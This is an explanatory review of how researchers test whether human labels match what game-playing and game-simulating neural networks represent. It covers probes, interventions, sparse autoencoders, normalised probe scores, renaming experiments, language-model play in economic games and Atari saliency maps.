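# Do human labels match what game-playing networks represent?

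## Game-playing networks, human labels and how the two are compared

A game-playing network is a neural network that receives the state of a game as a list of numbers and returns numbers that are used to choose a move. People describe the network in words, calling a patch of the screen a coin, a position unsafe for the king, or a run of moves a plan to push a box. These words may not match anything the network computes. Researchers test for a match in three main ways. They train a small model to predict the word from the network's internal numbers, they change those numbers and check whether play changes accordingly, or they pick one internal element, name it, and check whether the name fits on positions they have not yet looked at.

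### From a position to a move

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, has a typical design. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2021) describes its input as a vector of real numbers that encodes the position, possibly earlier positions, and details such as castling rights. The numbers form a stack of board-sized grids called planes. One plane might hold a 1 on every square with a white pawn and a 0 everywhere else.

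These numbers pass through a series of layers made up of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input, and the activations of one layer feed the next. A representation is a pattern of activations that carries information about something in a form that later layers can use.

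The network ends in two branches, called heads. The policy head gives a probability for each move, and the value head gives one number. In AlphaZero, that number lies between −1 and 1 and estimates the result of the game, according to *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020). In a video game, it usually estimates future reward instead. The agent is the whole learned system that chooses moves, and it can include more than the network. AlphaZero also runs a tree search, which tries out continuations, using the policy to decide which moves to look at early and the value to judge the positions it reaches. A remark about "what AlphaZero sees" may therefore be about the search rather than the network.

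The weights start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps. Some training data consists of recorded moves. The network receives a position from an old game, and training makes the player's move more probable. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, learned partly from 30 million positions by human experts (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026) and partly from games against itself. Networks can also learn from reward, a number that the game gives, such as points for collecting an object. *Diversifying AI* (2023) defines reinforcement learning as learning which action to take in which situation to collect the most total reward.

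Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the network supplies its own opponent and the reward is the result of the game. At each turn the search counts how often it visited each move and turns the counts into a set of probabilities, π, that are usually better than the network's own first guess, p. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without human games, ran 1,600 simulations for every move. When a game ends with result z (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win), training changes the weights θ to reduce the quantity that *Chess AI* (2021) gives as

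(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared difference penalises a wrong forecast v of the result. The logarithm term penalises a policy that differs from the one the search produced, and the last term keeps the weights small. The formula contains no human labels such as "fork" or "king safety". A network can become very strong without such labels, so it may have learned the players' categories or quite different ones that also win games.

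### What people label, and McDermott's warning

Human words attach to inputs, to states, to outputs and plans, and to internal features, and each use needs its own evidence.

An input label, such as "this is a coin", names something the network receives. The label is correct about the game because the game's designer drew the coin, but the network gets coloured pixels and could use anything that always appears with the coin just as well. A state label, such as "black holds E6", describes the situation. The rules determine whether it is true, and a program can compute it for every position. It is therefore a concept in the strict sense, meaning a label exact enough to compute or annotate throughout, whether or not the network represents it.

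Labels for outputs and plans describe what the agent does or is about to do, such as "it will push the box left". Anyone can check this prediction against the next few moves. Calling it a "plan" also implies that something inside the network represents the push before it happens, which observers cannot establish by watching the moves. Labels for internal features, such as "coin detector", describe a unit or a pattern of activations, and the game's rules don't determine whether these labels are correct.

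Confusion starts when people take evidence for one kind of label as evidence for another. In some older programs, there was hardly any question of whether a human concept was present, because the programmer put it in by hand. NeuroChess, a program from 1995, took the number of weak pawns as one of its inputs, according to *Chess AI*. AlphaZero receives the board without such features. If it represents anything like "weak pawn", it learned to do so in training, and researchers have to examine the network to find out.

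The computer scientist Drew McDermott described the underlying mistake long before such networks existed. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), he complained of researchers who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then took the names as descriptions. He called such names wishful mnemonics. He wrote that a researcher who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" (quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). His remedy was to call the loop "G0034" and see whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. Paine (2009), in a short commentary also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, says that such a name records what the programmer would like the program to do.

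Mitchell found the same habit in talk about game-playing systems. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, said of one match that "AlphaGo thought it would win" only near the end. A plainer version might be that the program's estimate of its chances became high only late in the game. This loses very little of the meaning, and anyone with the program's output can check it. Mitchell accepts that experts may use such phrases as shorthand, but argues that the shorthand misleads the public and can shape how experts think about their own systems.

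Unlike in McDermott's case, people name a learned network's units after training, often based on a handful of positions in which the unit happened to be active. His remedy of starting with a neutral name still works. Researchers can call a unit "unit 34" and then test whether "coin detector" describes it accurately.

### Reading a label with a probe

A probe is a small separate model that predicts a label from the network's activations. Suppose the network plays an invented board game in which two players place stones and capture by surrounding, and the label is "white threatens a capture". Researchers collect several thousand positions and use the rules to compute the label for each. They run the network on every position, with its weights frozen, and record the activations of one layer, say 512 numbers per position. They then fit the probe on some of the games and score it on the rest.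 Splitting the data by game is safer than splitting it by position, because neighbouring positions in one game are nearly identical and a probe could score well by memorising them.

A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the 512 activations, add a constant and output "threat" if the total is above zero. A nonlinear probe has its own layers between the activations and the output. It can find information that a linear probe would miss, but more of the computation that identifies a threat can then happen in the probe rather than in the network.

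A high score on new games shows that the layer contains information about the label. If the probe is linear, a weighted sum is enough to extract that information, and the network's next layer also computes weighted sums. A low score is weaker evidence. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the insides of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to extract it.

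### Changing the activations

An intervention changes activations or weights while the network runs, to see whether the output changes as expected from the label. For the threat label, researchers take a position in which white threatens a capture and run the network up to the layer they probed. They change that layer's activations so that the probe outputs "no threat", then run the remaining layers as usual. If the network relies on this information, it should assign lower probability to black's defensive moves. A change of the same size in a random direction should not have that effect, and the original change should not disturb unrelated parts of the policy.

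One version removes information. Let h be the list of activations and w the list of weights in a linear probe. Amnesic probing, as Barez and colleagues describe it, replaces h with

h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

which deletes the part of h that lies along the probe's direction and leaves the rest alone. With only two activations, h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The probe now reads the same value in every position, and researchers measure how much the network's play suffers. Another version, activation patching, copies activations from a position with a threat into the run for a position without one. If the policy turns to defence, the copied activations were enough to bring about the change.

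Removing the information that a label describes may also damage other information that shares the same direction, so play may get worse for reasons unrelated to the label. If play doesn't change, the network may still use the information, because it may have a second copy elsewhere. The result also depends on which layer and units the researchers alter.

Liu and Chen (2026) report a demanding test of intervention in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. They trained a network with 192 internal numbers to predict the motion of two colliding objects. They then altered those numbers once, along only four directions, to represent a different velocity for one object, and let the network continue unaided for twelve steps. The predicted motion followed the altered velocity closely enough to pass criteria they had fixed in advance. Their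 edits to position failed the controls for specificity, which shows that an intervention can succeed for one label and fail for another in the same network.

### Naming a feature and checking the name

Probing starts with a label and looks for it in the network. Researchers can instead start with the network's features. A feature is a direction in activation space, or one unit of a sparse dictionary, that researchers treat as a single element of the representation. Individual network units often make poor features, because one unit may respond strongly to several things that a person would consider unrelated.

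A sparse dictionary is a model that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many. The commonest kind is the sparse autoencoder. It might turn 512 activations into 4,096 features, of which perhaps 32 are active for any one position, and then rebuild the original 512 numbers from those few. In the standard form, training reduces the sum

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where h is the original list of activations, ĥ the rebuilt one, and z the list of feature values. The squared part rewards accurate rebuilding, and the other part rewards keeping the features quiet, with λ setting the balance. A transcoder works in a similar way, but it learns to produce the output of a layer from that layer's input. Nothing in this training refers to human words, and some of the dictionary may be useless. Barez and colleagues report that in a badly tuned dictionary 10 to 50 percent of the features may never or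 hardly ever become active.

To name a feature, a researcher or an automated system looks at the positions where it is most active and proposes a label for what they have in common, such as "threat detector". The label is then checked on new positions by comparing how often the feature is active when white threatens a capture with how often it is active when white does not. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023), a study of a network that processes photographs, found that some proposed labels did poorly on this kind of comparison. The unit labeled "dishrag" fired on 76.8 percent of dishrag images and on 49.5 percent of all others. The unit labeled "river" fired on 23.3 percent of river images and 22.3 percent of all others, so the label was almost no help in predicting when the unit fired. The unit labeled "display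 board, marker" fired less often on images of its supposed subject (30.5 percent) than on all others (54.8 percent).

Features found with sparse dictionaries can also be mislabeled. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports many features whose automatic labels matched neither the inputs that activated them nor the effect of turning them up. It adds that published examples tend to come from the most successful features, so the share of failures is unclear.

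A name that passes the check describes when a feature fires, but not what later layers do with it. Barez and colleagues call something a "feature" only if its activation both predicts a concept and influences behaviour connected with that concept. Researchers have to intervene on the activation to establish that influence.

### What a probe score is worth

Probes take little compute to train, and much of the evidence about game-playing networks consists of probe scores. A probe score alone is weak evidence of what a network represents, because the input may already reveal the answer, the probe may have learned the task itself, or the network may never use the information the probe found.

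Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, offers a remedy for giveaway inputs. Before looking at the probe's score, researchers declare a set of simple inputs that involve none of the computation they are interested in. The floor is the best score that a predictor can reach from those simple inputs alone. The ceiling is the best score that a predictor can reach from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

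U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The score is accuracy for categorical labels and R² for continuous quantities. R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for.

Suppose that in the invented game, a probe for "white threatens a capture" has an accuracy of 0.90 on test positions, and the declared simple input is the number of stones on the board. In one batch, every position has twenty stones and white threatens a capture in 55 percent of them. The stone count doesn't help there, so the best guess is always "threat", which gives a floor of 0.55. In another batch, half the positions come from the opening, where threats are rare, and half from the end of the game, where they are common. Guessing from the stone count alone is right in 90 percent of these positions, so the floor is 0.90. The full board determines the label, so the ceiling is 1 in both batches. It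 would be lower if the network saw only part of the board.

| Test positions | Probe | Floor | Ceiling | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with twenty stones | 0.90 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Openings and endings mixed | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| All with twenty stones, part of the board hidden | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

A score of 0.90 is impressive in the top row but uninformative in the middle row, where a model that had learned only to count stones would have scored as well.

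Garg found cases of this sort among published probes of language models. One set of probes predicted the coordinates of places in New York City from a model's activations, with an R² of 0.22 for a smaller model and 0.36 for a larger one. Predictions from the spelling of the names alone reached 0.33, presumably because many names contain a borough or a street number. Similarly, one linear probe for disc colour in Othello-GPT, a network trained on Othello moves, scored below a baseline that ignored every flip.

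The reference points also help avoid the opposite error, which is to take a drop in the probe's score as a sign that the representation has broken down. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of simulated studies and then tested them under distribution shift, on data unlike the training data. The probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less of the information. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while U rose from 0.78 to 0.82.

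U depends on the choice of simple inputs, and a critic can always propose a richer set. Garg therefore recommends reporting several floors, each including the inputs of the one before. Researchers usually have to estimate the floor and the ceiling, and setting either too low makes U too high. When U is zero, the score provides no evidence that the activations contain anything beyond the simple inputs, but they still may.

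A different control is needed to check whether the probe learned the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used probes on the language model ELMo to predict each word's part of speech from a set of 45 tags. For comparison, they built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because these tags were arbitrary, a probe could succeed only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

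A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were nearly equal in accuracy on the real task, but the nonlinear probe could learn almost any assignment of tags, so its success was much weaker evidence about ELMo. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, it still scored 97.2 on the real task, and its selectivity rose to 16.6.

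Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need controls but objected to this one. In real English "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best way to solve the control task is to memorize each word's tag, so it hardly resembles the real task. The objection also applies to games, where positions rarely repeat exactly and nothing obviously corresponds to a word. A useful control has to scramble the label while preserving any shortcut the researchers worry a probe could use.

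*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) checks for a shortcut in language models that write out their reasoning. The possible shortcut was how far along the reasoning a hidden state came from. One control gave all states at the same step a single random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same step. In a board game, the move number could be a similar shortcut. Researchers studying the game Hex used scrambled boards as their control.

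Neither U nor selectivity measures whether the network uses the information. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. In the invented game, a network might have to compute white's threats to find its own captures, but choose its defensive moves by some cruder rule. The probe would score well, the floor would be low and performance on the control task would be poor, but it would still be false that the network defends because it has detected the threat. For this reason, Garg presents the normalised score as a complement to interventions. The score establishes how much a correlation can show before anyone has changed an activation.

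## What a game means to a person and what the network receives

A person who opens a new video game already knows, for example, that lava burns, keys open doors and ladders are for climbing. A network that starts from random weights has none of this knowledge, so anything it represents about lava has to come from patterns in its inputs and rewards.

### The numbers themselves

Take noughts and crosses, with X in the centre and O in the top left corner. In planes like AlphaZero's, with one for each player, the position is:

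| | X plane | O plane |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| Middle row | 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 |
| Bottom row | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |

Moves are numbers from 0 to 8, and if the program picks action 8, an X appears in the bottom right corner.

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 12,288 in all. The coin in CoinRun, a platform game, is a small group of pixels with high red and green values and low blue values. The actions are numbered too, perhaps 0 for left, 1 for right and 2 for jump.

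Othello-GPT receives a list of moves and no board. If the squares are numbered from 0 to 63, row by row, the opening F5, D6, C3 becomes 37, 43, 18. The network is trained only to predict the next number in the list, with no reward from the game.

### The renaming argument

Suppose someone renames every observation, every action and every element of a game's story, one-to-one, and leaves the rewards and the rules of movement alone. Let f give the new name of each situation s and g the new name of each action a. The two games have the same structure if

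P′(f(s′) | f(s), g(a)) = P(s′ | s, a) and R′(f(s), g(a)) = R(s, a)

where P is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and R is the reward.

Here is an example with five squares in a row. In the first game, a traveller dies in the lava on square 1 (reward −1) and wins by reaching the water on square 5 (reward +1). Either event ends the game, and all other steps earn 0. In the second game, the player is a fire spirit that dies in water and wins by reaching lava. The programmer also gives the squares new codes and swaps the action numbers, so a step right is action 1 in the first game and action 0 in the second. The last two columns show the value of each step, assuming the best play afterwards and that each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9.

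| Square | First game | Second game | Step left | Step right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lava, code 1 | water, code 4 | game over | game over |
| 2 | sand, code 2 | ice, code 1 | −1 | 0.81 |
| 3 | grass, code 3 | snow, code 5 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 4 | mud, code 4 | ash, code 2 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 5 | water, code 5 | lava, code 3 | game over | game over |

A simple learner keeps a table with one value for each pair of code and action, all starting at 0. After each step, it moves the value for the code and action it just used halfway towards the sum of the reward and 0.9 times the best value on the next square. When the traveller steps right from square 4, its learner's value for code 4 and action 1 rises from 0 to 0.5. When the fire spirit makes the same step, its learner's value for code 2 and action 0 also rises from 0 to 0.5. If the two learners also make matching random choices, their tables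 correspond entry for entry from then on. Neither table distinguishes lava from water, because the words were never part of the input.

Entering square 1 still ends the game with a loss after the renaming, and a network can represent this role because it affects reward. Similarly, a wall blocks movement whatever people call it. The word "lava" also means molten rock from volcanoes, but that meaning doesn't affect the game.

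If a researcher labels situations "next to lava" in the first game and "next to water" in the second, the yes-or-no labels are the same, so the probe gets the same score. A high score may show that the network represents a deadly neighbouring square, but it provides no evidence that the network represents the rest of what "lava" or "water" means.

### Where networks are not indifferent

The learner in the example treats all codes as unrelated, but many networks don't. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, worked out which renamings matter for which networks. In a fully connected network, every unit receives every number from the layer before. If the network's first weights are independent random draws from one distribution, shuffling the input numbers the same way in every example makes no difference to common training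 methods, because the shuffle only rearranges weights that were random anyway.

A convolutional network slides a small window of weights across the image, combining neighbouring pixels and applying what it learned in one place everywhere else. Li and colleagues constructed a task that such a network can learn from a constant number of examples, while a fully connected network needs a number that grows with the square of the input size. Shuffling the pixels of every frame would destroy this advantage, but swapping the red and blue values within each pixel would not, because every pixel stays where it is. Renaming the inputs therefore leaves a convolutional network unaffected only if it keeps the spatial layout, and even then a redrawn object may be easier or harder to pick out.

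Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, tried a more extreme renaming on text adventures. In *Zork I*, for example, the player reads about an oriental rug, types "move rug" and uncovers a trap door. They replaced every description and command with a code such as 0x6fc, which stood for a fixed random vector, so even texts that differed by one word had nothing in common. They trained an agent from scratch on each of 12 games. It finished with 25 percent of the available points on average, against 21 percent for the same agent with the real text, and did worse on only one game.

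The set-up made this easier, since the agent trained and played on the same game and chose from a short list of valid commands, so memorising what worked was often enough. Meaning helped more when Yao and colleagues moved agents from *Zork I* to *Zork III*. An agent that had also learned to reconstruct its commands as text scored around 1 point, while the agent with random codes scored about 0.3. *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (2022), a reply, concluded that the value of language understanding depends on the kind of challenge, and that agents can benefit from combining both sorts of representation.

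### People and agents in redrawn games

For people, renaming makes a large difference. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a platform game with ladders, spikes, a pink enemy, a key and a door. The player earns +1 for reaching the door with the key and nothing before that. They redrew the game in several ways but kept the same structure, reward and shortest route to the goal. For each version, they recruited 120 new players online, who knew that the arrow keys were the controls but didn't know the goal.

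A learning agent, a convolutional network with an added reward for curiosity, played smaller copies of some versions because the full game was too hard for it. A dash marks versions with no agent result.

| Version | Minutes (people) | Deaths (people) | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | baseline |
| Objects and ladders are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | no significant change |
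| Misleading pictures: enemy and spikes look like coins and ice cream, key and door like hazards | 6.1 | 13.7 | – |
| Plain blocks among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | no significant change |
| Empty space has textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | no significant change |
| The same, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | nearly twice as many steps |
| All object cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 | – |

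Three more versions kept the pictures and changed how the game responded. Ladders that needed an unusual sequence of keys raised the time to 3.6 minutes and the deaths to 6. Turning the game on its side, so that gravity pulled sideways, raised the time to about 3 minutes and increased deaths, as did reversing the arrow keys.

The players' routes suggest what they had learned from the pictures. Nearly everyone in the original game fetched the key before going to the door, but only 42 of the 120 players did so when both were plain blocks. Misleading pictures slowed people down more than uninformative ones.

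The agent's results broadly fit the renaming argument, though they are averages over five runs that finished the game, and so few runs could easily miss a modest difference. The exception was the version in which no two platforms looked alike, where the agent learned more slowly. Each screen of the original still corresponded to exactly one screen of this version, so a learner with a separate entry for every screen would not have slowed down. Dubey and colleagues attribute the agent's trouble to its convolutional layers, which apply what they learn about one texture to anything that looks similar.

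The agent was still no better than people at learning the game. In a simpler pair of games, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal pictures and 6,500 with the redrawn ones. The agent needed about 4 million for each version.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2019), in *Human-level but not human-like*, found that an agent solved a static game faster when its only input was its own location than when it received the picture. This is probably because, when nothing else moves, the location contains most of the information the agent needs, and the pixels add thousands of numbers to process. People also finished sooner when they could see only their own location than when they saw a picture that violated their expectations.

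### Players that learned from text first

The renaming argument assumes training from scratch, so it does not cover players built on language models, which have already been trained on text where "lava" and "water" appear in different contexts. A model with this kind of background can bring outside meanings into a game even if it only helps the player. In *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026), a model trained on images and text scored past frames to decide which ones an agent should learn from. The researchers then drew keys as lava and doors as boxes, but only in the helper model's copy of the frames. The agent learned more slowly and succeeded less often, even though its own inputs and the game stayed the same.

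Economic games let researchers measure the effect of a story while the payoffs stay fixed. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) wrote 40 stories for each of seven games. They used some of the stories to fit a simple formula that predicted a model's choices from the payoffs, then compared it with a formula fitted to a story they had held back. The gap between the two, called total variation, runs from 0 to 1 and should be close to 0 if only the payoffs matter. It measures how badly predictions carry over to a new story, not the share of choices that changed.

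The gap averaged 0.349 across four models. It was 0.052 for choices between lotteries, but 0.525 for both the Dictator game, in which one player decides how much to give another, and the Trust game, in which a player hands over money hoping to get some back. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the average gap from 0.373 to 0.326. The gap fell by 80 percent in games with an explicit payoff table, but rose by 21 percent in the Ultimatum game, where the second player can reject an unfair offer.

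In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the story told about the game can change what players choose. In one common version, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a higher score whatever the other player does. In *Same Game, Different Story* (2026), Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues reconstructed cooperation rates from the charts of a 2024 study by Lorè and Heydari. GPT-4 cooperated in none of 300 runs when the story was a business meeting and in about 99 percent when it was a conversation between friends. The older GPT-3.5 cooperated in 9 percent of runs with the business story and 32 percent with the friends story.

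Newer models also respond to context. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models stories about matters such as autonomous weapons, each with the structure of a known game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, both players cooperated 47 percent of the time. When given only the payoffs, the models chose the self-interested equilibrium about 91 percent of the time. This comparison is less clean than one that changes only the names, because a story about weapons also implies harm to people who don't appear in the payoff table. A model that cooperates may be responding to that harm.

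Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found that three larger models cooperated in every round of a Prisoner's Dilemma when they had to answer without reasoning first. The models still did so when the researchers removed the game's name or rescaled the payoffs, but not when they replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels. A smaller model mostly defected, but changing its activations along one direction at a single layer could shift its choice from certain defection to near-certain cooperation. An action's English name affects play in these models, which cannot happen in the five-square game.

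Not every story has such an effect. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) recast a game about contributing to a common fund as a community project, and its models behaved much as before. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, disguised noughts and crosses as a game of picking numbers from 1 to 9, in which the first player to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The disguise is exact, as this grid shows:

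| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, so taking 5 means taking the centre. In a harder version, which adds 5 to every number and sets the target at 30, two of six models made clearly fewer optimal moves (GPT-5 nano fell from 88 to 79 percent), while the other four did as well as before or better. The contrast with the Prisoner's Dilemma may arise because the rules of noughts and crosses determine which moves are good, whereas a story about friends can change what a player should be trying to achieve.

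A language model may play just as well after a game's names are changed because it still recognizes the game, so stable play doesn't show that names have no effect on it. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, replaced every name in 360 planning puzzles with random strings. Conventional planning programs ignore names, so their results stayed the same. GPT-5 dropped from 205 solved puzzles to 152, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 245 to 231. On the 45 puzzles from the box-pushing game Sokoban, GPT-5 dropped from 15 to 7 and Gemini only from 15 to 14. Gemini regularly identified these puzzles as Sokoban in its written reasoning, from their structure alone, so it could still use what it had learned about the game under its usual name.

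## Atari games: saliency maps and probes of learned simulators

In the late 2010s, researchers often used saliency maps to try to explain agents that play Atari games. A saliency map is a picture that marks the parts of an input that most affect an output.

### Blurring the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made their maps by blurring small areas of the screen. Their agents received an 80-by-80 greyscale frame and returned an estimate of future reward and one number per action, called a logit, from which a final step computes the move probabilities. To measure how much the area around pixel (i, j) matters, they mixed the frame I with a blurred copy A:

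I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

The symbol ⊙ multiplies matching pixels, and M is a soft spot that is close to 1 at (i, j) and fades to 0 further away. If the ball is at (i, j), the mixture smears it and leaves the rest of the screen sharp. They ran the network on both frames and computed

S(i, j) = ½ ‖L(I) − L(I′)‖²

where L is the list of logits. Suppose the logits for three actions are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1 on the real frame and 1.0, 1.5 and 0.1 when the ball is blurred. The differences are 1, −1 and 0, so the saliency at the ball is 1. If blurring a corner of the screen changes a single logit by 0.1, the saliency there is 0.005. They repeated this for every fifth pixel in each direction and coloured the frame accordingly, with a separate map for the reward estimate.

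Such a map measures sensitivity to a blur, but people infer much more from it. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall so the ball can bounce around above it. Greydanus and colleagues saw the value output become sensitive to the far left of the wall and remain so for 70 frames, and wrote that the agent had entered a "tunneling mode". In Pong, their agent was sensitive to its own paddle but hardly to the approaching ball. They concluded that the agent attended to little besides its paddle because the game is predictable enough for it to rely on a precise series of actions.

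The agent's memory could also explain the Pong map. These agents carried information over from earlier frames, and the blur affected only the current one. An agent that had followed the ball up to that point might lose sight of it for one frame without changing its move.

The choice of method also affects which objects a saliency map highlights. *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) compared several methods that calculate sensitivity from the network's gradients instead of blurring the screen. On the same type of Breakout agent, one method strongly highlighted the ball but not the paddle, while another highlighted both.

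Saliency maps do better on narrower questions. Greydanus and colleagues trained some agents on frames with "hint pixels" that revealed an expert's move, and others on frames where these pixels were random. They could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly differed. Of 31 students who compared two such agents, 35.5 percent picked the one trained without real hints as more robust before seeing the maps, and 58.1 percent did afterward. Telling these agents apart only requires knowing which region of the screen affects the output, which is what a saliency map measures. The claim that "the agent aims for tunnels" is broader because it is about a category of situations, wherever they appear on the screen.

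### Turning a story into a prediction

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. In all 46, researchers took the bright areas to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they went on to explain its behaviour. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues could not see how to falsify one of the claims, that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

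They proposed writing each claim in a fixed form: a concept is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which leads to a certain behaviour. One such claim about Breakout is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and therefore steers the ball there. If this is true, moving the tunnel should move the saliency with it. They tested this in Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the position of each object. The game itself therefore draws the altered screens, unlike blurred ones.

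Shifting the wall and its tunnel sideways made the saliency on the tunnel weaker to the left and stronger to the right. Mirroring the wall did not move the saliency pattern to the other side with the tunnel, whether or not the ball and paddle were mirrored too. The saliency depended heavily on location, which counts against the claim that the agent represents tunnels in general. The agent may still have learned about tunnels in the places where it usually digs them, and a mirrored wall may be unlike anything in its training. The test also measured saliency rather than where the agent sent the ball, so it didn't settle whether the agent aims at the tunnel.

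Their other two tests used Amidar, a maze game in which the player has to cover every passage and avoid enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it or made it count down from 3,000. Play got worse by differing amounts, usually because the agent died early, while the saliency of the score stayed close to its original pattern over time. With one type of map, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was only 0.04 to 0.27. That map correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but it gave little indication of how much each change would reduce the agent's reward.

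The last hypothesis was that the agent picks out enemies close to it. If so, an enemy's saliency should have a clearly negative correlation with its distance from the agent. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the correlations for the five enemies ranged from −0.30 to 0.12. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, the correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.04.

A saliency map supports an explanation of an agent's behavior only if the map would be less likely were the explanation false. A bright tunnel is likely if the agent aims for tunnels, but it may be just as likely if the value output responds to any gap on the left of the screen, in which case the map gives no reason to favor either explanation. In Pong, Greydanus and colleagues took a dim ball to suggest that the agent no longer needed to track it, but a bright ball would have suggested that the agent was tracking it, so either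 map could have fitted the explanation that the agent was skilled. Altering the game helps because the competing explanations then predict different results. The same reasoning applies to attribution, a related technique that researchers have used on CoinRun.

### Probing networks that simulate a game

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed activations instead of marking the screen, and studied the learned simulators IRIS and DIAMOND rather than networks that play the games. A learned simulator, or world model, predicts what comes next from recent frames and actions, so an agent can practise in it instead of in the real game. IRIS compresses each frame into a 4-by-4 grid of codes and predicts the next codes with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. DIAMOND generates the next frame as an image by gradually removing noise.

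Zhang ran 10,000 frames of each game through the simulators and took the true positions and scores from the Atari's memory. The table gives R² on Breakout for each simulator's best layer. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

| Source and type of probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with random weights | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
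| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

In Pong, which has no bricks, linear probes for the ball reached 0.97 on IRIS and 0.98 on DIAMOND.

The near-perfect probe results for the paddle and the game score mean little, because raw pixels do just as well and leave almost no room for improvement. The ball is more interesting, but the part of IRIS that compresses the frame already gives 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, before the transformer has predicted anything. With 0.83 as the floor and 1 as the ceiling, the transformer's 0.85 gives a U of only 0.12. A probe of single frames cannot fully test Zhang's suggestion that the compression stage locates objects while the transformer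 handles their motion. The pixel baseline for the ball may also be too low. Each frame contains 12,288 numbers, more than the number of training frames, so a linear probe could fail even though the ball is plainly visible.

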